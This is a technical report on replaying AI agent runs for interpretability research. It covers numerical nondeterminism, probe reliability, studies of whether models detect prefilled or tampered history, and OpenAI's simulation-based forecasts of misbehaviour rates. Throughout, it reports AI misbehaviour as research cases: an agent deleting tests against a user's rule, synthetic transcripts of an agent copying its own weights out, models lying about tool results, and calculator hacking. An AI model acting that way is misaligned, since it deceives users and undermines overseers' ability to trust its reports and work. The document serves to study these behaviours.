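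Context compaction causes the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the user said at the start that the agent must never change tests, a later summary left this out, and the agent then deleted a test. In a replay of the full transcript, a probe might show that the model represented the rule when it deleted the test. Researchers could conclude that the agent knowingly broke the rule, even though the live model no longer had it in context. They need the original summary and whatever else the scaffold kept, because asking the model to summarise the history again may produce a different text. They should also treat the stretches before and after a compaction as separate contexts. In one incident covered later in this report, the stated beliefs of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 shifted after compactions.

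If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the replay also has to exclude notes written after the event, which a search might otherwise return. If the original run used a steering vector, the replay has to apply it wherever it was active, even if the researcher is studying only one token, because attention carries the vector's effects from earlier positions to later ones.

### Why the same input can give different numbers

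Even with a perfect record, the arithmetic may differ. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

In the first sum, rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to $10^{20}$. Each step in a transformer adds up thousands of products, so adding them in a different order produces many much smaller errors of this kind.

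The order of addition usually changes because of batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. A GPU gives the same answer every time it repeats the same multiplication in the same set-up, but the software divides long sums among the chip's processors differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so a user can send the same prompt twice and get slightly different numbers.

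Replay also differs from the live run because it processes the agent's text in one pass, while the live model used a cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens. Thinking Machines describes software that sums attention in blocks of 32 positions and handles cached and new positions separately. With 80 cached positions and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached positions and two for the new ones. If it processes all 128 at once, it needs only four blocks, and this different grouping changes the rounding.

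Some servers also compress the cache to save memory, for instance by storing its values as 8-bit numbers. A replay with an uncompressed cache is then more precise than the live run, so the two do not match.

Rounding can have larger effects in a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In the model behind T1, the router chooses 8 of 256. If the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have scores of 2.001 and 2.000, a rounding error of 0.002 can swap them. The token then passes through a different expert, and the layer's output can change abruptly.

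### How large the differences are

Small numerical differences can change what a model writes. Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen3-235B, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to finish a job that normally took 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs also affect the output, and that early rounding differences can lead reasoning models to produce different chains of thought.

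Comparisons of two engines on the same tokens come closer to a read-only replay. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, generated about 20 million tokens with a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and passed them through a training engine. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the engines' next-token predictions was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without experts). When the group recorded the expert choices made during generation and had the training engine reuse them, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing accounted for most of the extra mismatch relative to the dense model.

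Other groups found similar but smaller gains. *Relax* (2026) cut the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% by reusing expert choices. Yang and colleagues combined this reuse with exact token ids and cut the average gap from 0.021 to 0.013, although both figures include the effect of weight changes between generation and training. Their routing records took 1.5 kilobytes per token, or about 48 megabytes for a run of 33,000 tokens.

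Even when the experts match, the rest of the computation can still differ. *miniTE* (2026) compared engines that used 4-bit numbers. With the experts fixed, expert-layer outputs still differed by relative distances of roughly 0.04 to 0.76, partly because differences had built up in earlier layers. A replay at the upper end of that range would be of little use for studying those activations.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for probes. It tested 768 probes on three dense models while varying batch size and number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved activations by about 1% of their length. The effect was about eight times smaller in float16, which keeps more digits but covers a narrower range. Gemma-3-4B's activations overflowed that range and became unusable.

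The noise had little effect on the probes' verdicts. When the probes were run on the same prompt in two set-ups, 0.076% of verdicts changed. None changed in 32-bit arithmetic when only the batch size differed. During generation, rounding sometimes changed the text, and some verdicts changed with it. At the twentieth generated token, 12.9% of verdicts flipped where the two runs had produced different tokens, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched. The lower figures apply better to a read-only replay, which keeps the text fixed. Resampling and re-enactment generate new text, so verdicts may change more often.

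At the twentieth token, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelled out. A replay study should therefore count changed verdicts case by case. Flip rates may also be higher for agents. Khatri used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, batches of at most 16 and two fairly easy classification tasks, and expects safety probes on harder cases to be more sensitive.

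A replay can match the live run exactly if the live system was built for it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents an inference engine that shares its low-level code with the trainer and uses batch-invariant operations, so that both give identical log-probabilities. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by computing with integers, and expert selection was the same on every type of hardware tested. Neither method helps with a run already completed on an ordinary server. A deterministic replay of that run will give the same result each time, but that result may differ from what the live model computed.

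### The checks in order

Researchers should first check that the token ids of every call exactly match those in the live record. Activations before the first mismatch are still valid, because later tokens cannot affect them, but everything after it is suspect. If the ids are missing, cache statistics can hint at a mismatch. Servers reuse earlier work when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as the last one, and Gupta and colleagues discovered their fault when this reuse dropped to zero in the middle of runs.

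The next check compares log-probabilities. For each token $y_t$ that the agent wrote, the gap is

$$\Delta_t = \log p_{\text{replay}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{live}}(y_t).$$

Both the average gap and the largest gaps are informative. In the zero-mismatch study, ordinary engines agreed closely on average, but some single tokens had gaps near 1.0, meaning one engine gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. In one case the live engine wrote "The problem states that", while the trainer favoured a colon and a line break after "states". So a few large gaps are normal, but a raised average suggests a wrong prompt or model.

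The two sets of log-probabilities must describe the same distribution. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) points out that the values an engine reports may not come from the distribution it sampled from. For example, some sampling methods discard unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The check is also weak where the next token is almost certain, such as a closing bracket, because even a poor replay will predict it. Researchers should look separately at tokens the model was unsure about.

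If the live system logged activations, the third check measures the relative distance $\|h_{\text{live}} - h_{\text{replay}}\| / \|h_{\text{live}}\|$ at each layer. Khatri found that rounding noise grew little with depth, so a sudden jump at one layer suggests a specific fault. For example, if the live run had steering at layer 20 and the replay does not, the activations will match until layer 20 and differ from there on.

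Full activation logs are bulky, but a compressed version may be enough to check a replay. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for customers to check that a provider is running the promised model. The method multiplies each activation by a fixed random matrix to reduce it to a few numbers, then compares the results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, while detecting an 8-bit cache in a mixture-of-experts model took up to about 20 tokens. A match shows that the model produces these activations when it processes the text but, as Karvonen and colleagues note, it does not show that the model wrote the text.

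For a mixture-of-experts model, the last check is the share of expert choices at each layer that match between the recording and the replay. If researchers force the replay to use the recorded choices, agreement is guaranteed, so they have to judge the replay's fidelity from the log-probabilities and activations instead. Without forcing, the 10% disagreement that Ma and colleagues found is a rough guide to what to expect between two engines. That much disagreement may be acceptable for a probe on the residual stream, but it is too much for a claim about what a particular expert did.

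### A probe score near its threshold

Suppose a probe flags the calendar agent whenever its score is above 0 (the numbers here are invented). Just before the deletion, the live score was +0.03, so the probe flagged the agent. The replay has the same token ids but gives a score of −0.02, so the probe doesn't flag the agent.

Rounding alone could explain the change. Let the activation have 4,096 entries and a length of 100, and let noise move it by 1%, a distance of 1. If the probe's weights $w$ have length 2 and the noise $\delta$ points in a random direction, the score typically changes by about

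$$\frac{\|w\|\,\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{2 \times 1}{64} \approx 0.03.$$

This would make no difference to a score of 3, but it can easily change the sign of a score of 0.03. Real noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so researchers should measure its effect on the probe they are using.

To measure the noise, they run the same token ids ten times, varying the batch size and how the software divides up the prompt. They vary these because an unchanged set-up may give the same score every time, which would hide the noise. Suppose the ten scores are 0.03, −0.02, 0.01, 0.04, −0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01. Their mean is 0.01 and their standard deviation is 0.026. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.026 \approx 0.037$, and three times that gives a tolerance of 0.11.

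The live and replayed scores differ by 0.05, which is within the tolerance of 0.11, so the flip is not evidence that the replay is faulty. Researchers also can't tell from the replay whether the probe would have flagged the agent live, and they should call any replayed score within 0.11 of the threshold undecided. If a replay without the system prompt gave −0.60, it would differ from the live score by 0.63, nearly six times the tolerance, which would suggest a mistake in the rebuilding.

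Ten runs of one prompt give only a rough estimate, so a real study would use many prompts and include the live engine if possible. Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerance from a pool of set-ups they considered acceptable, with different GPUs and ways of dividing the work. Choosing the pool takes judgement. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they left out of the main pool the implementation from Hugging Face, a popular library for research on open models. That implementation differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did. Interpretability researchers who replay runs with the library may face a similar gap.

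A tolerance that is too wide will hide real faults. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled different GPUs for this model, their main test of generated tokens could no longer reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Researchers can test whether their tolerance is too wide by introducing faults on purpose, such as removing a tool definition or loading an older checkpoint, and seeing whether the checks catch them.

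## Checking who wrote the history the model sees

Even a replay that matches its record token for token can put the model in an unusual situation, because the model may not have written the assistant turns it sees. This happens when researchers feed one model's run to another, or when they write part of an agent's turn themselves to see how it continues (prefilling). A model that notices it didn't write those turns may behave differently than it would in deployment, and its activations may change even if it doesn't notice.

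### How authorship can affect a model's state

A transformer keeps no separate record of which words it wrote. If the model under study wrote the assistant turns live, a read-only replay of the exact tokens therefore restores the model's live state, and authorship adds no error. The same holds if the live context contained text from elsewhere, such as another model's compaction summary, because the model read that text in the live run too.

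Replayed runs can mislead researchers when the model did not write the history it reads. For example, a model that would almost always have repaired the date function may be given a leap-year run in which it appears to have deleted the user's test, written in words it would not have used. Its activations can reflect this mismatch, and a researcher may mistake them for the activations that lead the model to delete a test itself.

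Surprise gives one way to measure the mismatch. The surprise of a token $y$ is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gave it. The entropy of a prediction is the average surprise to expect if the token really comes from that prediction. When a model samples from its own predictions, surprise and entropy match on average. If another author draws tokens from a distribution $q$ instead, the model's average surprise is

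$$H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $H(q)$ is the author's own entropy. The second term is the KL divergence between author and model, which is zero only if their predictions are identical.

Models trained as assistants respond to whether they wrote the text they are reading. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers. Every model made more confident (lower-entropy) predictions while reading its own answers than while reading any other model's. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed no gap. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and clearest at about 70 billion.

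The model's internals differed too. Llama read conversations in a fixed format, with assistant turns written either by Llama itself or by a small Qwen model. The directions that encoded entropy and surprise in its activations when it read its own turns were nearly at right angles to the corresponding directions when it read Qwen's. A probe for the model's uncertainty trained on its own text could therefore fail on text from another source. The experiment does not isolate the effect of authorship, since the Qwen turns presumably differed in content and quality as well. Asvin G. and Lindsey also did not test agent runs, in which a model's own words alternate with large amounts of tool output.

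Text from the same weights can also affect a model as another writer's text would, if it was written in a different context. When a user asks Llama to think of a food, it tends to settle on one before it writes its first word. Asvin G. and Lindsey started Llama's answer with "Haggis is", an opening Llama had written for a prompt about haggis. Llama's later predictions were less certain than when the same opening followed the haggis prompt. In a replay, then, history counts as the model's own only if the same model wrote it in the same context.

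### Measuring whether models can tell

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study with several researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, provides the most detailed behavioural evidence. It distinguishes detection from resistance. Detection means that the model, when asked, correctly reports that someone inserted or edited its earlier text. Resistance means that the model stops following the inserted text and returns towards its usual behaviour, whether or not it mentions the insertion.

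The group used 1,527 trivial choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. It avoided harmful text because a model might reject it through safety training without recognising that someone else wrote it. The group asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions that the model answered the same way every time. Eight models had enough stable preferences to study, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had 652.

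The group then tampered with the model's side of the conversation in three ways:

- Tampered reasoning placed a half-finished chain of thought before the answer, and the model had to continue it.
- A tampered answer supplied roughly the first 25 words of the reply and stopped mid-sentence.
- A tampered past turn added a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer.

In the main comparison, the tested model had written the inserted text itself when told to argue for a given option. The researchers then asked it whether all the earlier assistant text was genuine, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. A second model judged resistance from the final position.

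When the inserted reasoning argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 reached 67.6% balanced detection accuracy and 48.6% resistance. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on tampered and untampered text, so that 50% is chance. Opus 4.5 never disowned untampered text, so its score means that it caught about 35% of the insertions:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.352 + 1) = 0.676.$$

It caught a similar share of tampered answers but only 9% of tampered past turns.

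Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models, kinds of tampering and directions (correlation 0.08). With tampered reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted without reporting the insertion in 25% of trials and reported it without resisting in 11%. In the remaining trials, it did both (about 24%) or neither (about 40%). A study that measured only detection or only resistance would miss many of the affected runs.

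Detection and resistance depended on different features of the text. The group had four other models rephrase the insertions while keeping the position and arguments the same. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It had almost no effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's preference. A model that simply goes back to its usual answer counts as resisting, so resistance alone is weak evidence that it detected the insertion.

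Tampering was harder to detect when the inserted text imitated the model more closely. When the writer of the insertion first saw five of Opus 4.5's ordinary answers, the model's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for answers, and from 9% to 0% for past turns. Low detection can also mean that the text was not strange enough. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions written in all capitals and 96% of those written in a babyish internet dialect.

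The headline figure for tampered reasoning may partly reflect formatting. The researchers could not insert text into closed models' hidden reasoning, so they put it in the visible reply between thinking tags. When Opus 4.5 correctly detected tampered reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited unusual structure, mainly those tags. These explanations may not reveal what led to the answer, but they are a reason not to apply the figure to natively hidden reasoning.

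The group repeated the test with questions about ethics and power-seeking. With tampered reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from about 49% to 87%, while its detection accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. It tended to treat the inserted passage as its own mistake or to object to the question. So in a safety test, a model can refuse to continue a bad course of action without recognizing that the history is fake.

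### The same question in agent runs

Wang and colleagues next used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights out of a company. They cut each transcript off late in the misconduct, had the tested model continue it, and then asked who had produced the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

This answer was correct, but the test had no control for false positives. A control would need transcripts of actual misconduct by Opus 4.5, which are hard to obtain. Without them, nobody knows whether the model recognised text it hadn't written or would deny any misconduct attributed to it.

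Ordinary tasks allowed a fairer comparison. Six models worked on software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark and took part in agent tasks and chats generated with Petri, a tool in which an auditor model converses with the model under test. The group then asked models about their own and other models' transcripts, using four wordings of the question. The table gives balanced accuracy for three models. The plain question is whether the model generated the messages or someone inserted them. The next is only whether the model wrote every word. The detailed question includes an explanation of prefilling and a list of signs to look for.

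| Model and transcripts | Plain question | No mention of insertion | Detailed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench | 80.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench | 54.3% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-bench | 41.0% | 42.2% | 58.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Petri chats | 52.3% | 55.2% | 52.3% |
| Opus 4.6, Petri chats | 49.8% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Petri chats | 74.0% | 53.5% | 72.9% |

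Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own work in coding runs but hardly better than chance in chats, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did the reverse. A general ability to recognise one's own work should not depend this much on the task or the phrasing of the question, so the models were probably using cues specific to each set of transcripts.

One such cue was success. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to label a coding run as their own if it had solved the problem. In one case, Gemini read a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and answered that it remembered "the whole thinking process". This bias complicates replay research because researchers mostly replay failures, which these models are less likely to label as their own.

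Another cue came from Inspect, the framework the researchers used to run the tests. Inspect stored an identifier with each GPT-5.2 message. When the researchers reloaded the saved transcripts and sent them to another model, Inspect could append the identifier to the assistant's message as a block of coded text inside a hidden tag. These tags appeared in the raw requests to the model but not in Inspect's transcript viewer. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages. Keeping the tags shifted its answers on chats by 24 percentage points. On coding runs, the shift was about 9 points in the opposite direction, but with 47 runs per condition, that is a difference of only four runs.

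To compare models on the same material, the group also built a controlled test of 2,772 items from 198 existing conversations. It replaced one assistant turn with text from another source in most items and left the turn alone in the rest. Fourteen models rated how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited the turn. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o and two other older OpenAI models scored below chance because they tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious than the replacements.

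The tested models had not written the original conversations either, so this test measures whether a model notices a turn that doesn't fit its surroundings, not whether it recognizes its own writing. When the group asked the models only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. A model's failure to mention tampering in a resampled run is therefore poor evidence that it has accepted the history as its own.

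### Reading a "not me" answer

Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of why these answers need a control. On SWE-bench, it answered "not me" almost regardless of who wrote the transcript, including for most of its own successful runs. If it had been tested only on transcripts it hadn't written, it would have seemed excellent at spotting them.

What matters is how much more often a model disowns foreign history than its own:

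$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{not me} \mid \text{foreign})}{P(\text{not me} \mid \text{own})}.$$

The 88% figure for misaligned transcripts is hard to interpret because the study does not show how often Opus 4.5 would disown its own misaligned runs. If it would disown 5% of them, the ratio of the two rates is about 18, and a "not me" answer is strong evidence of foreign text. If it would disown 80%, the ratio is 1.1, and the answer is almost no evidence.

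A low ratio need not mean that the model lacks the relevant information. With the detailed question, Opus 4.6 reached 86.3% on the same kind of coding runs. The plain question may have made it too ready to answer "not me", even if it could tell its own runs from others. A model's own transcripts may also look unfamiliar to it after reloading if the software has removed reasoning or changed the formatting.

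A model can also claim text it didn't write. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found that models often claimed harmful inserted answers as intended, and that when models disowned these answers, they mostly cited safety or refusal. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports a direction in that model's activations that controls claims of authorship. Depending on which way the model was steered along it, the model claimed or denied writing every text, regardless of who had written it. If researchers steer a replayed run and then ask the model about its history, its answers may partly reflect the steering.

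### From behaviour to internals

Wang and colleagues measured only what models write. Their experiments show that foreign history can change behaviour, which is enough to cast doubt on a rate estimated by resampling after such history. They don't show whether it changes the particular activations behind an interpretability claim. A probe for a file's programming language might work equally well on foreign history and the model's own, while a probe for whether the agent expects the user to object might not.

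Asking the model who wrote the history cannot settle this either. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied how Llama reports a prefill by overwriting its stored representation of the user's request. For example, when the user had asked for any food and the inserted answer was about haggis, they substituted the representation of a request for haggis. Llama then stopped reporting the insertion, even when they made the change after it had finished answering. The part of the change that produced this effect lay outside the directions that encode entropy and surprise. Llama therefore seems to check for an insertion only when it needs to report one, and to use a different mechanism from the one that makes its predictions less certain. So a model can answer that it wrote the history even though its internal state differs from the one it would have had if it had.

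These results come from models that developers have since replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are several versions old. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, but this is closer to a measure of how well a model resists prefills than of how well it detects them.

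In a newer test of recognition, *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models whether the assistant, the user or the system had written the preceding message. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for messages from the user or the system. Only seven passed, all of them among the 13 models with an internal signal that the paper calls a self-index. If the signal and the ability were unrelated, the chance of this would be 0.4%. The result suggests that what some models report is linked to their internal signals, but recognising one's role in a conversation is a different task from spotting a forged turn. Neither this result nor the earlier one can replace a test on the model a researcher plans to study.

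### A procedure for replay studies

The first step is to list which model and version wrote each assistant turn, including summaries and any text the scaffold inserted. Where possible, researchers should use the studied model's own history from the same context. For rare behaviour, they may need thousands of runs to collect enough cases. If they use any other history, they need to test how much it affects their findings.

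Editing a transcript can leave in text that the model wrote but would be unlikely to write in the edited conversation. Suppose researchers delete the user's remark that the release is due tonight, but keep a later turn in which the calendar agent mentions the deadline. Without the user's remark, the agent would probably not have written that turn. Researchers can either let the model rewrite everything after the edit or test how much the leftover text matters.

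The most useful test compares histories the model wrote with histories another model wrote, matched for content. Researchers take the model's own runs and have another model rephrase the assistant's prose, leaving commands and tool results unchanged. They also have the studied model paraphrase its own prose, because rewriting can itself leave traces in the text. Then they replay all three versions and compare the measurement the claim depends on.

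Suppose, hypothetically, that a probe flags 90 of 100 original prefixes just before a test deletion, 87 when the studied model has paraphrased them, and 62 when another model has. Most of the loss then comes from the other model's style, and a low score on another model's transcript could be an artefact of who wrote it. If the probe instead flagged 88 of the prefixes the other model paraphrased, researchers would have some grounds for using it on other models' prefixes in similar tasks. This comparison varies only style. If the studied model never deletes tests itself, there are no original prefixes, and researchers can only make claims about how the model represents another agent's deletion.

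Before making any of these comparisons, researchers should inspect the raw request sent to the model, because a transcript viewer may hide part of it. They should remove anything the replay software added, such as Inspect's tags, but keep odd formatting that the live model also saw, since removing it would make the replay cleaner than the live run.

If the study generates new text, it should report detection and resistance separately. To measure detection, researchers should ask the model in several wordings whether its history was tampered with, and measure the false-positive rate on the model's own history, reloaded through the same software. They should ask on a separate copy of the run. The question cannot affect activations at earlier tokens, but an agent that continues after it knows that someone suspects tampering. For resistance, the baseline is how often the model changes course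 after its own untouched history. If the environment is also simulated, the model may change course for reasons unrelated to who wrote the history, which is why OpenAI separates errors that come from the prefix from errors that come from the environment.

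## Checking that replayed behaviour matches behaviour in use

To explain why an agent deletes tests, a researcher needs a replay in which the agent deletes them about as often as it does live, and in similar situations. If resampled agents almost never delete tests, the researcher is studying a few odd cases, and an explanation based on them may not apply to deployment. Read-only replay avoids this problem because the deletion is already in the record. But researchers who resample, patch or steer to find out what causes a behaviour need the replay to produce it.

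A single recorded deletion can't show whether a replay matches live behaviour. Suppose researchers cut the leap-year run just before the deletion, let the model continue 100 times and get four deletions. The replay may be faulty, or the deletion may have had only a 4% chance of happening live and been noticed because it happened. Even a perfect replay of runs chosen for their deletions will usually produce fewer deletions than the original runs did. A fairer test takes a random sample of live prefixes, resamples what the model does after each one and compares the overall deletion rate with the live rate.

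### How far apart two live samples are

Live behaviour varies too, because token sampling is random and users' requests change from week to week. Researchers therefore need to compare the difference between replayed and live runs with the difference between two sets of live runs.

Part of that gap is counting noise. If two samples of equal size contain $k_1$ and $k_2$ cases of some behaviour, and the true rates are equal, the logarithm of the ratio between the observed rates has a standard deviation of roughly

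$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_1} + \frac{1}{k_2}}.$$

With ten cases in each sample, the standard error of the log ratio of the two rates is 0.45, so the observed rates will differ by more than a factor of 2.1 about one time in ten through chance alone. With 1,000 cases in each, that factor falls to 1.08. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), OpenAI plots the range expected from chance as a funnel that narrows as behaviours become more common. When OpenAI simulated traffic for the earlier GPT-5.5 using GPT-5.5 itself, some of the gaps between simulated and live rates fell inside the funnel and several outside.

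The funnel doesn't account for real changes in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model. The new model made more difference only in the categories with the largest changes. OpenAI also updated system prompts during this time, so users did not cause all of the variation. Still, a replay whose rate differs from one week's by a factor of 1.3 may be as close to that week as the following week was.

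A small study can also pass this comparison even when replay changes the behaviour. With ten replayed and ten live cases, researchers would often miss a doubling of the true rate in replay, so they should report how large a difference their data cannot rule out.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The study by Williams and colleagues is the largest published comparison of resampled and live behaviour. Its purpose was to forecast how often a new model would misbehave before OpenAI released it. The method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

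1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has catalogued.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the models that grade the replies, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
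5. After release, apply the same graders to live traffic and compare.

The second step is resampling, in which the model generates a new response, usually following earlier turns it didn't write. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat.

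For GPT-5.4, the group forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or sexual material, and most of the rest concerned dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. The group registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation, registered revised forecasts on 20 April and did not look at the live results until 21 April. The group therefore made the revised forecasts after release but before seeing the live results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

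### How good the forecasts were

Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The correlation between forecast and live rates is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it appears, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others whichever model is in use. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, forecast rates correlate with live rates at about 0.88. The old GPT-5.2 rates, used without any simulation, correlate with the same live rates at about 0.87.

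The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among content categories whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. When smaller changes are included, the counts are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27.

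Overall, the simulation did not beat a forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Williams and colleagues scored each method by the probability it gave the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. That is some reason to use it when a model has changed a lot, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change.

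The overall result also depended heavily on a few common behaviours. The registered version gave the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7 because of a copying error. With the wrong figure, the simulation had the better average score, though not significantly (p = 0.20). The group found the error after seeing the results and corrected it, even though the correction counted against its own method. It also corrected the difficult-prompts baseline after seeing the results, so it does not treat the simulation's better result there (p = 0.047) as confirmatory.

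The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for five categories.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, and the live rate did triple. For violent wrongdoing, the forecast and live rates agree to the first decimal place. But as with a Level B correlation, matching rates don't show that the same kinds of request led to the harmful replies in both settings or that the model computed those replies in the same way, and an interpretability researcher would need to know both.

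### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live one, or because the old conversations differ from those the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by resampling GPT-5.4, after its release, on prefixes from its own live conversations.

Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it continues its own, and $r(5.4)$ for its live rate. Environment error is the gap between the last two. The model and the source of the conversations are the same, so apart from noise the gap comes from the simulation. Prefix error is the gap between the first two, where the model and the simulation are the same and only the conversations differ. On a log scale the errors add up to the error of the forecast:

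$$\log\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{prefix error}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment error}}$$

Suppose using old conversations doubles the forecast rate and using a simulation halves it. In base-10 logarithms, the errors are +0.30 and −0.30, so they cancel and the forecast is correct. If both double the rate, the errors add up to 0.60, and the forecast is four times too high.

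The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the live rate was 35.2, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 21:

$$\log_{10}\frac{1.7}{35.2} \approx -1.32.$$

Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, or 0.40 on this scale. Even if prefix error pushed the forecast down by that much, environment error accounts for the other −0.92, a factor of more than eight. If prefix error pushed the forecast up instead, environment error was larger, up to a factor of about 52.

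The group suspects that most environment error came from a difference between its software for generating replies and the live system's, which it has since fixed. Calculator hacking is also a misuse of a tool, so it could be especially sensitive to how the simulation set up that tool. An error this large would be serious for an interpretability study, because researchers would find about two cases in 100,000 simulated replies, compared with 35 in the same number of live ones. An explanation based on those two cases might miss whatever triggered most of the others.

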